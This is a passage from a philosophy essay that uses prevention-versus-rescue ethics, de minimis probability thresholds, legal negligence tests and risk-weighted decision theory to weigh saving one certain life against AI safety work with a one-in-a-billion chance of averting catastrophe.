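The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed that a health service can often prevent more deaths by slightly lowering everyone's risk than by helping the few people at highest risk. Suppose each of 300 million people has a two-in-ten-million chance of dying from a disease. Halving that chance barely benefits each person, but prevents 30 deaths. In *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, Kelleher (2013) argues that the case for such prevention is not weakened by the fact that it works by reducing many people's already small risks.

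One reason to think otherwise is that each person could easily give up so small a benefit. A one-in-ten-million risk of death is about what an average American accepts on an average car trip, perhaps just to buy a cupcake. Surely people could accept the same risk to let a dying patient have the money. Tony Hope replied with a thought experiment about a trapped miner. The more people join the rescue party, the safer each of them is:

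| Rescuers | Each rescuer's risk of dying | Expected deaths among rescuers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Each volunteer would rather join the largest party, but that party loses about ten people to save one, which is easy to miss when looking only at each person's tiny risk. Hope thinks a health service that pays for expensive rescues instead of cheaper prevention is like someone organising such a party.

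Kelleher finds Hope's argument ingenious but incomplete. Hope's rescuers take on a new risk, whereas people who miss out on prevention keep the risk they already had, and many people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to protect him. Hope also assumes that the badness of death is the only reason to save the miner. If the miner has a stronger claim to help than anyone else, saving him might be right even if more people die.

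Kelleher therefore considers people's claims, using a case from Norman Daniels. Alice will die unless she gets all five available tablets. Five other people each have a one-in-five chance of dying from the same disease, and one tablet each would remove that risk. Either choice saves one life in expectation, and Daniels thinks we have a stronger obligation to treat Alice because she is worse off. But he suspects that the concentration of risk may only break ties, in which case we should protect the others if that would save more lives.

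Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler deny that Alice has the strongest claim, because one of the others will eventually be dying too, and he will be just as real as she is. Kelleher objects that this makes a claim depend on what happens later. Suppose Alice has a 99 percent chance of dying, we cure somebody's headache instead of helping her, and she survives by luck. Brock and Wikler's view implies that she had no claim to the help and so we did not wrong her, which is hard to believe.

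Kelleher agrees with Daniels that Alice has the strongest individual claim, but he denies that this settles whom to help, even when the expected number of deaths is the same either way. He imagines two automated firing squads, only one of which can be stopped in time. One will shoot a single prisoner, and the other will pick one of 1,000 prisoners at random and shoot that prisoner. The single prisoner faces certain death, while each of the 1,000 has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, but Kelleher sees no reason to stop one squad rather than the other. If the concentration of risk on one person gives us no reason to choose when the number of deaths is equal, it cannot outweigh additional deaths.

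This case is persuasive because it changes very little except how concentrated the risk is. Both threats have begun, and exactly one person will die from each if nobody intervenes. Kelleher is unsure how much to rely on his intuition about it, but he adds that Daniels, Brock and Wikler all favour prevention when it would save more lives. Tomi Francis also argues that we should sometimes remove a small risk to many people instead of saving a few from certain harm, because judging claims only by people's prior risks gives identified victims too much priority. By contrast, Macklin and Cowan's *Given Resource Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs From Treatment To Prevention* (2012) defends putting people who already have HIV first.

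Kelleher also considers the argument that rescue comes first because people can often lower a small risk themselves. Someone who could take a cholesterol drug might exercise instead, but a patient with kidney failure cannot treat himself. Kelleher replies that many patients could once have avoided their illness, and that people have little reason to go to any trouble for a tiny reduction in their own risk. The argument is weaker still for AI, since nobody can make themselves noticeably safer from an AI catastrophe through ordinary precautions.

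However, the firing squads do not fully match the running case. If nobody stops the squad with 1,000 prisoners, one of them will certainly die, so stopping it is like sending the boat that has room for ten passengers and will certainly save ten. AI safety work is more like the boat that could carry everyone but will probably sink. Kelleher would say that each person's claim is the same in both cases, because it depends on her risk beforehand. He gives good reasons to reject the objection that AI safety work does too little for each person. But the objection that the work will almost certainly save nobody is about gambling with lives, and would apply equally to a risky rescue.

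### Are people already in peril from AI?

Anyone who ranks rescue above prevention has to decide whether AI safety work is rescue or prevention. One could say that people now alive are already in peril, because AI development may end in catastrophe unless somebody changes its course, just as the automated squads will fire unless somebody stops them. Or one could say that the peril lies in the future, because a catastrophe will happen only if people go on to build a system that can cause one and fail to control it. Both descriptions can fit the same facts and the same estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

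If people are already in peril, AI safety work is an attempt to rescue 8 billion people, and ranking rescue above prevention gives her no reason to save the stranger instead. She could still appeal to the fact that his death is certain or that she has met him. On Miller's view, having met him is enough to justify saving him. But if she would help him only by giving to a hospital, she has to argue that a certain rescue should come before an uncertain one.

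If later choices will create the danger, the AI safety work is prevention, and the stranger comes first in the ranking. But it is hard to believe that when the danger begins matters so much. Suppose engineers discover a fatal flaw in the plans for a dam and can correct it only before the concrete sets. The people in the valley below are safe today. It would be absurd for the engineers to give those people's safety less weight until water is rising behind the dam, when it would be too late to help them.

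The engineers may reasonably stop to save a drowning worker if they can correct the plans tomorrow. Similarly, a donor who expects AI safety work to be just as useful next year has a good reason to help the stranger now. But somebody is always in present peril, so a person who always puts rescue first will never get round to prevention. Miller avoids this problem by limiting the duty to people one actually encounters, but that excludes most local aid. A defender of the ranking can either widen the duty to include the hospital, which leaves no room for prevention, or keep it so narrow that it rarely requires anyone to choose the hospital over AI safety work.

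If later choices will create the danger, the people who make those choices have the first responsibility for preventing it. Miller thinks that when several people could carry out a rescue, the duty belongs to the whole group until they divide it fairly. If five bystanders could each save one of five swimmers and four of them walk away, the fifth bystander owes a rescue to only one swimmer as a matter of justice. The fifth bystander has a very strong reason to save the other swimmers, and perhaps a humanitarian duty to do so, but would not wrong them by failing to.

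In another of Miller's cases, a lifeguard insists on finishing his lunch while a bather drowns. A bystander may force the lifeguard to go in if he can. If the bystander has to go in himself, he may demand compensation afterwards. AI companies have an even clearer duty than the lifeguard, because they would be creating the danger, and governments are responsible for restraining them. An ordinary person who does AI safety work is mostly making up for what companies and governments have failed to do. On Miller's account, she may well have a humanitarian duty to do this work, but nobody has a right to it. The same is normally true of a gift to a hospital, so his account gives her no reason to rank one above the other.

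## Whether a very small chance can be ignored

The person in the running case may have a simpler reason to save the stranger. A one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe seems negligible, and people ignore very small chances every day. Most drivers do not consider the risk of a fatal crash when they decide whether to go to the shops. Risk managers call a risk that one may ignore *de minimis*, a term the philosopher Martin Smith traces to the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". A de minimis threshold is a probability so low that one may ignore anything less likely. If one in a billion is below that threshold, the AI safety work has no weight in her decision and she should save the stranger.

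### Three thresholds

A threshold could apply to any of three probabilities. The difference made by AI safety work, *d*, depends on the chance *p* that a catastrophe will happen without the work and the chance *s* that the work would prevent that catastrophe. As long as the work cannot backfire,

*d* = *p* × *s*.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten, and a researcher's work has a one-in-100-million chance of preventing it. Her work lowers the risk by one in a billion, as in the running case. An engineer who could deflect an asteroid with certainty would lower the risk by the same amount if the asteroid had a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth.

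| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the effort would prevent it | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety work | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |
| Asteroid defence | 1 in a billion | certain | 1 in a billion |

If people may ignore a catastrophe whose probability is below one in a million, the engineer may stay at home but the researcher may not. If the threshold applies instead to the chance that their help would succeed, only the researcher may stay at home. If it applies to how much their help would lower the probability of the catastrophe, both may.

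We cannot tell from the example of driving to the shops which threshold people have in mind, because staying at home removes the whole risk of a crash, so the danger and the difference made are equally small. But the researcher and the engineer would save the same number of lives in expectation, and it is hard to see why only one of them should be excused. A threshold on the difference made treats them alike, so it is the easiest of the three to defend.

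It is also the one that matters most for AI. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) distinguishes the argument that catastrophes are too unlikely to consider from the argument that one person is too unlikely to affect them. Even the very conservative estimate it cites for an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years, one in a thousand, is far above a threshold of one in a million, but the difference made in the running case is far below that threshold.

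### How the law treats small risks

Courts often have to decide whether a careful person could have disregarded a small risk of injuring somebody. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. Someone is negligent if he omits a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident and *L* the loss it would cause. If leaving a barge unattended creates a 1 percent chance of a $500,000 loss, the expected loss is $5,000, and an owner who could remove the risk by paying a watchman $1,000 ought to do so. The formula contains no threshold. If the loss is large enough and the precaution cheap enough, a very small probability is sufficient.

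English law has allowed a small risk to be ignored, but the test does not depend on probability alone. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman standing in the road. Balls had been hit out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. Lord Reid asked whether the risk was so small that a reasonable person would have thought it right to do nothing about it. He added that the seriousness of a possible injury mattered as well as its likelihood.

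Reid explained the limits of that decision in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a 1966 Privy Council case. A ship's crew had let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged two other ships. The oil was very unlikely to ignite, but the ship's engineer could have stopped the spill without difficulty or expense. Reid held that a reasonable person neglects even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineer had no such reason, so the company that had chartered the ship was liable. Reid did allow reasonable people to disregard far-fetched possibilities.

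In all these cases, somebody's own activity created the danger. The cases are therefore a better guide for an AI company than for a donor, who did not create the risk from AI. A company that could cheaply remove a small risk of catastrophe is in much the same position as the ship's engineer, and the small size of the risk would not be a defence.

Section 323c of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence not to help in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected, in particular when helping would not put one in substantial danger or breach other important duties. English common law imposes no general duty to rescue. A passing stranger may legally let a child drown, although a parent or someone who put the child in danger may not. If the stranger in the running case collapsed on a German pavement, the law might require the person beside him to help, but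 it would not require her to do AI safety work or give to a hospital. Since English law doesn't even require the rescue at the pond, the absence of a legal duty is weak evidence against a moral one.

### Why anyone would want a threshold

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. His argument uses the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to her expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. But half of all games return only $2, and nobody would pay a fortune to play.

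In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) describes a version of the game from Monton in which the prizes are days of life and there are at most 999 tosses. The average prize is 999 days, so someone with 1,000 days left to live who cares only about the expected number of days would not object to staking 999 of them. He would have a seven in eight chance of being left with fewer than ten days.

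Monton's other example is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward for a small sum. Kosonen retells a version in which a stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He claims that the brewery supplying the pub also develops vaccines but needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a tiny chance of saving humanity seems to be worth far more than £2. Kosonen points out that Pascal would do better to give the money to an organisation that works on preventing such catastrophes, but he would still have to base his decision on a tiny chance.

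Monton wants to avoid fanaticism, the view that however good a certain outcome is and however small a chance is, that chance of a good enough outcome would be better. A threshold blocks fanaticism by giving sufficiently small probabilities no weight.

Supporters of thresholds disagree about where to set them. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon chose one in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, reasoning that sensible people do not worry about that risk. The Marquis de Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton's threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails fifty times in a row.

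The person in the running case cannot appeal to Monton's threshold, since one in a billion, roughly the chance of thirty tails in a row, is about 2 million times larger. She needs a threshold closer to Buffon's or Condorcet's, but those are much harder to accept when everyone's life is at stake. Under Buffon's threshold, she could ignore an effort that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 20,000, which saves 400,000 lives in expectation.

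Monton thinks that people may choose for themselves, within reason, the probability below which they ignore a chance. This is more plausible for someone gambling with his own money than for someone deciding whether to help others. If we could each choose how small a chance of saving people we may ignore, it would be too easy to escape a duty to help them.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, discuss the proposal to ignore risks below a fixed probability, such as one in a million. Martin Peterson raised the objection that it is hard to explain why one should ignore a risk of exactly one in a million but not one that is 0.001 percent larger. He replies that the limit is vague, just as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that even a vague limit cannot be the same for every population. A risk of one in 10,000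 to each person might be negligible in a group of a hundred. But in a population of 100 billion billion, even a one-in-a-trillion risk to each person would mean 100 million expected deaths. A threshold that depends on how many people are in danger already takes the stakes into account, which Monton's threshold was supposed to avoid.

Smith proposes letting people ignore possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) gives three arguments against this. Even if the proposal works, it may not let the person in the running case ignore the small chance of making a difference. A winning lottery ticket is very improbable but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. Likewise, it might not be abnormal for one of many contributions to AI safety work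 to turn out to be decisive.

### Where one possibility ends and another begins

Whether a possibility is below the threshold also depends on how finely one describes it. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game in which the player receives a number of dollars chosen at random from the whole numbers between −1 and some very large number. She should clearly play, since at worst she loses a dollar. But if the range is large enough, each possible result is less likely than the threshold. The game shows that one can't simply ignore every improbable outcome, though Pruss wants to improve the practice of discounting small probabilities rather than abandon it.

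Barrington gives a moral example in which two commanders each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray, and each may ignore probabilities below 0.3 percent. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 civilians inside. Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Boris is not permitted to fire. But each of Doris's two possible accidents has only a 0.2 percent chance, so she may ignore both and fire.

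The same trick would justify ignoring almost any danger from AI. If there is a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years, spread evenly over time, the chance that it begins in any particular hour is about one in 9 million. Someone who ignores any chance below one in a million could consider each hour of the century separately and conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

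The obvious reply is to count every AI catastrophe as one possibility and ask only whether one's work would prevent it. Kosonen thinks this is arbitrary, because one could equally well consider each kind of AI catastrophe separately, or combine AI with pandemics and asteroids. She also shows that grouping possibilities by how good their results are, which might seem more principled, can recommend an option that is plainly worse.

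Suppose that humanity will survive for another billion years unless a space programme extends that time. Two programmes cost the same, and their results depend on which of four events happens:

| Billions of years humanity survives | Event 1 (3%) | Event 2 (1%) | Event 3 (1%) | Event 4 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First programme | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Second programme | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The first programme is never worse than the second, and it is better if event 2 happens. Suppose the threshold is just above 2 percent and we compare each programme with doing nothing. The first has a 2 percent chance of giving humanity five billion years, and the second has a 1 percent chance, so we ignore both chances. This leaves the first programme with a 3 percent chance of two billion years and the second with a 4 percent chance, so the second looks better. A threshold of 2 percent is absurdly high,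 but a much lower one can produce the same mistaken ranking.

### What the ignored possibilities would have told us

Once a possibility is ignored, its probability and stakes no longer affect the choice. In another of Barrington's cases, a rule lets a doctor ignore risks of death below one in 500,000. An ordinary dose of vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. If the doctor adds a chemical to turn the dose pink, the risk is a hundred times as high, or one in a million. Both risks are below the threshold, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer the ordinary dose.

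Likewise, suppose a donor who ignores differences in probability below one in a million can support either of two AI projects at the same cost. One would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion and the other by one in ten million. She must regard them as equally good, although the first would save eight lives in expectation and the second 800.

Barrington also imagines a car that will set off all the world's nuclear weapons if it hits anyone. Surely its driver should take the day off rather than drive to work, even if the chance of hitting someone is small enough to ignore in an ordinary car. A threshold that ignores the stakes cannot explain why, because it treats the same chance as ignorable in both cars. Hand's formula explains it easily.

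Supporters of thresholds can soften their view by using the ignored possibilities to break ties. The doctor then chooses the ordinary dose. This version also explains why someone who could lower everyone's risk by pressing a button, without giving anything up, should press it. But Barrington shows that breaking ties this way doesn't always work. A surgeon must choose between two brain implants for a patient with severe depression. Each has the same chance of curing her and the same tiny chance of paralysing her, but if she is paralysed, only the second will also cure her depression. The surgeon should choose the second. But if she isn't paralysed, her genes determine which implant works, so neither is at least as good as the other whatever happens. A rule of choosing the option that is at least as good whatever happens therefore cannot break the tie.

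Tie-breaking also makes no difference when helping has a cost, however small. Suppose a person could spend a penny to lower the chance that everyone dies by one in 2 million. This would save 4,000 lives in expectation. With a threshold of one in a million, she would still be free to keep the penny.

Ignoring a possibility can also distort other decisions that depend on it. Barrington imagines someone who has promised not to play the trumpet while his housemate Leonard is at home. Leonard is there only one night a year, chosen at random, and the trumpeter may ignore chances below one in 350, so he may play. A rich friend then offers the trumpeter a bet that wins him a billion dollars if Leonard is at home and loses him a penny if Leonard is not. The trumpeter must refuse this excellent bet because he has treated the chance that Leonard is at home as zero.

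He could use one threshold for the promise and another for the bet. But the friend can combine the promise and the bet in one choice by offering a gold trumpet that comes with the bet and a silver one that doesn't. If the trumpeter ignores the chance that Leonard is at home, the bet looks worthless. If he considers it, and his duty to keep his promise is absolute, he is not allowed to play the gold trumpet. Either way, he will prefer the silver one.

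An AI company could make the same mistake. If its managers treat a small chance of catastrophe as zero when they decide to release a system, they will also see no reason to pay for a cheap way to shut it down. If they judge the risk real but acceptable, they can release the system and still see a reason to pay for a way to shut it down.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023), a later paper on building absolute prohibitions into AI systems, suggests rounding the expected seriousness of a violation instead of its probability. One may then ignore a small risk of killing one person but not the same risk of killing a billion. The paper is about duties not to kill, but if we apply the idea to rescue, it does not favor the stranger, because any unit of rounding large enough to reduce eight expected lives to zero would also reduce the stranger's one life to zero.

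### Small chances that add up

A risk that seems negligible when taken once may not be negligible when taken many times. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, imagines that a patient has swallowed poison and you can bring him one of two antidotes. The reliable one will certainly save his life but leave him with a headache. The chancy one has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, but otherwise will save his life and cure the headache too. It seems permissible to bring the chancy one, just as you may drive a friend to the airport to spare her the underground.

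If you may do this for one patient, it seems you may do it for each patient in a long series, since the risk to each is the same. Among 10 billion patients, about ten will die on average, and the chance that nobody dies is only about one in 22,000. So, to cure some people's headaches, you may make it practically certain that others die. But most people think it is wrong to cure a billion headaches when you could save a life instead. Dougherty concludes that we cannot accept both judgements, and he doesn't claim to know which to give up.

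Parfit wrote that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it may affect very many people or when we will take it very many times. Dougherty rejects the exception for repetition, at least when the risks are independent. If you wonder on Tuesday whether you left the gas on, whether you should go back depends on the risk that day, not on how often you have gone back before. If all the trips home together would be worth the trouble, each of them is. Parfit's exception for large numbers of people, however, applies directly to AI risk.

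In the antidote case, each patient faces a separate risk, so with enough patients some deaths are nearly certain. Everyone who works on AI risk, by contrast, is trying to prevent the same catastrophe, so even a very large number of contributions may together save nobody. But those contributions can still add up to a reduction in risk that is far too large to ignore.

Suppose that a million people can each lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in a billion, and that their contributions simply add up. Together they lower it by

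1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,

which saves 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 8 million lives in expectation. A threshold of one in a million excuses every one of these people, because each person's difference is a thousand times too small. Yet the difference they make together is a thousand times larger than the threshold. If they all rely on the excuse, none of the work gets done.

Some philosophers would accept that each person is excused from contributing. Barrington cites Miller and Sartorius, who argued in 1979 that it is often both rational and moral to let others contribute, because one's own contribution has a negligible chance of deciding the outcome. That may be acceptable if enough other people contribute anyway, but it is much less so if everyone follows the same reasoning and nobody contributes.

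Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a similar problem for regulators. Suppose a chemical will almost certainly kill one person in a large country, but the risk in each district is below the threshold. If each district decides for itself, every district will ignore a nearly certain death. A regulator could instead apply the threshold to the whole country, but then she would have to consider everyone whom the chemical might ever affect, including in combination with other chemicals that people may introduce later. No ordinary person can do this, so the threshold does not make her decision simpler.

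Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that Aven and Seif have defended the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. A regulator with little time may need a rule of thumb about which risks to examine first, but such a rule does not show that the risks she leaves aside have no moral importance.

One could avoid the problem of the million people by asking whether everyone together has a large enough chance of making a difference. Kosonen discusses several ways to justify this. One is that a group may have reasons to act that give each member a reason to do her part. Julia Nefsky argues that a person can help bring about a result without making the difference between success and failure. Someone who votes for the winning candidate has helped elect him even if he wins by thousands of votes. These ideas do not depend on consequentialism,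 and many people already think about voting this way.

On this approach, the threshold will rarely excuse anyone from AI safety work. Kosonen, using deliberately cautious assumptions, says that spending $1 billion on it might lower the risk by at least one in 100,000, while a single $10,000 donation would lower it by only one in 10 billion. She concludes that thresholds are not a good argument against working on such risks. Either each person must consider what everyone can achieve together, or following the threshold leads to disaster in cases like that of the million people.

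However, considering the group also has an odd result. Suppose only one person can lower AI risk, and only by one in a billion. She is excused because her chance of making a difference is below the threshold. If a million others become able to help, she is no longer excused, although her own work still saves only eight lives in expectation. It would be simpler to say that those eight lives matter whether or not others can help.

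Many people's small chances also may not add up. In Kosonen's example, even if an enormous number of people each pay Pascal's mugger, they are still very unlikely to get anything, because all their chances depend on whether he has magical powers. Likewise, if a million people test the same mistaken idea about AI safety, they may achieve no more than one of them would. But then each of them makes less difference than we supposed, and a calculation of expected lives already takes this into account.

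Greaves and MacAskill defended acting on small chances by comparing them to the small gain in safety from wearing a seat belt. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but it doesn't follow that people should make any sacrifice whatever for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit. This objection is fair, because a driver can fasten her seat belt in a second and, by making a habit of it, lower a considerable lifetime risk. The comparison supports taking small chances seriously when the sacrifice is small, but it does little to show that one should give up a much larger certain benefit for them.

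### Two islands

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* offers an argument about this kind of choice. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of a rescue boat can head for only one of them. He can certainly reach the small island, where one person lives. Four people live on the large island, but he has only a one-in-three chance of reaching it through the rough sea.

Kowalczyk first supposes that the captain has lost the address book and doesn't know who lives where. Each of the five people then has a one-in-five chance of being on the small island and a four-in-five chance of being on the large one. If the captain heads for the small island, each person has a 1/5, or 3/15, chance of being saved. If he heads for the large island, each has a chance of 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15. Heading for the large island therefore seems better, since it gives everyone a better chance of survival.

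Now suppose the captain finds the address book. Each choice will save as many people as before, in calm or rough weather. If it doesn't matter which people he saves, heading for the large island must still be better. By the same reasoning, if *n* people live on the small island, *m* on the large one, and the captain reaches the large one with probability *p*, heading for it is better whenever *p* × *m* is greater than *n*. However small *p* is, this is true if the large island has enough people.

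We can adapt the argument to the running case by supposing that nobody knows which of the 8 billion people is the dying stranger. Saving the stranger would then give each person about a one-in-8-billion chance of being saved. The AI safety work would give each person about a one-in-a-billion chance, which is eight times as high.

This should worry even people who ignore small probabilities in their own lives. Someone may refuse to give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a larger one, but nobody on the islands faces that choice. Each of them only has to compare two chances of surviving, and it would be foolish to prefer the smaller one. A threshold for the group would therefore require the captain to ignore a chance that no individual on the islands should ignore. Kowalczyk also compares only deaths with deaths, so he doesn't need to assume that many small pleasures can outweigh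 one life.

But the argument shows only which choice is better. To conclude that the captain *ought* to head for the large island, Kowalczyk would also have to assume that "ought" is transitive, which he admits is more controversial. The runaway train case that Mogensen discusses is a reason to doubt it. Someone could also say that once the captain knows who is on the small island, that person has a special claim to help. Kelleher's firing squads count against this but do not rule it out. Someone who dislikes gambling with lives may prefer the certain rescue whether or not the chance of reaching the large island is above a threshold.

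Kowalczyk thinks people may still have good reason to hesitate about particular cases. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a one-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. That is 1.25 lives in expectation, slightly better than saving one person for sure. But if the estimate could be off by even one in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives. A sensible person could agree that a tiny chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for sure, and still doubt that this donation offers such a chance.

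The same applies to AI safety work. It saves eight lives in expectation if it lowers the risk by one in a billion, but only 0.8 if that estimate is ten times too high. The running case stipulates the figure, but people may hesitate over the case because they have a reasonable doubt that anyone could know the figure. If so, their hesitation is not good evidence for a threshold.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* goes further, arguing that our evidence is usually too coarse to tell us exactly how likely very improbable outcomes are, and that this sometimes gives us good reason to treat their probabilities as zero. This is a sensible way to deal with the stranger in the pub, because Pascal has no real evidence that buying a pint would save humanity and might as easily imagine that it would do the opposite.

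Ignoring a small probability is less sensible when it is one share of a larger probability for which we have evidence. If we had good reason to believe that a million people, contributing equally, could together lower the risk by one in a thousand, we could calculate that each person's share is one in a billion without having to detect so small an effect directly. Treating every share as zero would imply that together they achieved nothing, which contradicts our evidence.

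## Whether one may prefer the certain good

Suppose that no chance is too small to count, so that even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone is worth something. The person in the running case may accept this and still prefer to save the stranger, because she would be sure of having helped. Many people feel this way about giving. According to Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, many are drawn to effective altruism because they want to be confident that they are doing good and not wasting their money.

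Risk aversion is a preference for a certain gain over a gamble with the same average gain, or sometimes a higher one. People are often risk averse with their own money, and few would blame them. It is less clear that one may be risk averse when other people's lives are at stake.

### Caution, solidarity and neutrality

Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* describes a captain who finds 50 people on an island during a storm. He can save 45 of them for certain, using a lottery to decide who stays behind, or attempt a rescue with a 90 percent chance of saving all 50 and a 10 percent chance of saving nobody. Either choice saves 45 people on average. If morality is risk averse, he must choose the certain rescue. If it is risk seeking, he must gamble, and if it is risk neutral, he may do either.

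Yeo mentions two arguments for caution. Lara Buchak argues that we do not know how the people on the island feel about risk, so we should choose the safer option on their behalf. Keeney argues that we may have a duty to guard against the worst outcome. Here that is the death of all 50, which can happen only if the captain gambles.

Neither argument supports saving the stranger. The worst outcome in the running case is that everyone dies. That could happen whatever the rescuer does, but AI safety work makes it slightly less likely, so a duty to guard against the worst outcome favours the work. As for people's own attitudes to risk, even a very cautious person has no reason to want a lower chance of survival, so Kowalczyk's argument about the two islands applies to her too.

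Frances Kamm's argument for gambling appeals to solidarity. The captain who saves 45 people abandons the other five, whereas if he tries to save all 50, they face the danger together. But Kamm requires the chance of saving everyone to be significant. Yeo suggests that 90 percent might be significant and 10 percent might not, so one in a billion is surely far too small.

Solidarity also fits the running case badly because the stranger will be dead before the AI safety work could protect him. On the island, by contrast, everyone whom the sure rescue might save also has a chance in the gamble. Some philosophers favour gambles because they give everyone some chance of survival, but the 8 billion already have a chance, and the stranger has none unless somebody helps him.

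Neutrality follows from assuming that one should maximise expected value and that each additional life saved matters as much as the last. The second assumption is very plausible. A second million pounds usually matters less to someone than the first, which explains much of people's caution about money, but the fiftieth person on the island has as much to lose as the first. In *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason…?*, Snowden (2015) argues that risk aversion is unjustified when one's preferences are altruistic. Neutrality leaves the captain free to choose only because both options save 45 people on average. When one option saves eight people on average and the other saves one, a neutral person must think the first is better.

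Yeo also asked people online what the captain should do. Some considered the choice above, and others a choice between saving five people for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of saving all 50. The least popular of the three answers was that he must choose the sure rescue, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Yeo found no evidence that the answers depended on whether the chance was 90 or 10 percent. About half the participants failed an attention check, which left only 98 usable answers. The result is some evidence against the idea that common sense requires choosing the certain good, but we can learn little from it about a one-in-a-billion chance.

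### A way to measure caution

The choice between one certain life and eight expected ones depends on how cautious someone is. Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility takes this caution into account. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) explains the theory with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. She can visit one nature reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers 50 on average, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

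In an ordinary expected value, each outcome's weight is its probability. Buchak allows the weight to depend also on how good the outcome is compared with the others. With two possible outcomes, one starts with the value of the worse one, *w*, and adds the improvement that the better one, *b*, would bring. If *p* is the probability of the better outcome,

risk-weighted value = *w* + *r*(*p*) × (*b* − *w*).

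The function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, she is neutral and the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², she is cautious, and a one-half chance of an improvement gets a weight of only one quarter. The second reserve is then worth 0 + ¼ × 100 = 25 species to Sheila, so she goes to the first. It would be quite cautious, but not absurd, to take the same attitude to rescues and consider an even chance of saving 100 people only as good as saving 25 for certain.

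### Caution about what?

In the running case, the result of this formula depends on whether the person is cautious about the number of people she herself saves or the number who are alive in the end.

If she is cautious about the difference she makes, saving the stranger is worth one life. The AI safety work has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people, so with *r*(*p*) = *p*² it is worth

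(1/1,000,000,000)² × 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000008,

or 8 billionths of a life. Much milder caution would also favour the stranger. If *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, she will prefer to save him whenever *k* is greater than about 1.1. With *k* = 1.1, she would consider an even chance of saving 100 people as good as saving about 47 for certain.

Now suppose she is cautious about how the world goes. Humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. The AI safety work raises the chance of survival by one in a billion, so it adds

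8,000,000,000 × (0.950000001² − 0.95²) ≈ 15.2 lives.

Saving the stranger adds one survivor only if there is no catastrophe, because otherwise he dies with everyone else. Saving him is therefore worth 0.95², or about 0.9, lives.

| | Save the stranger | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved, as in the running case | 1 | 8 |
| Cautious about her own difference | 1 | 0.000000008 |
| Cautious about how the world goes | 0.9 | 15.2 |

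Someone who is cautious about how the world goes will value the AI safety work more than a risk-neutral person does, just as cautious people buy fire insurance even though their houses will almost certainly not burn down. If we represent this caution by squaring the probabilities, a tiny chance of success counts for almost nothing, but a small increase in a chance that is already 95 percent counts for nearly twice as much as it otherwise would.

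The AI safety work would be better unless humanity's chance of surviving was below about 6 percent. This holds even if the stranger's rescue is worth a full life when a catastrophe comes later, as one might argue because he will have had some good years.

### Wanting to make a difference

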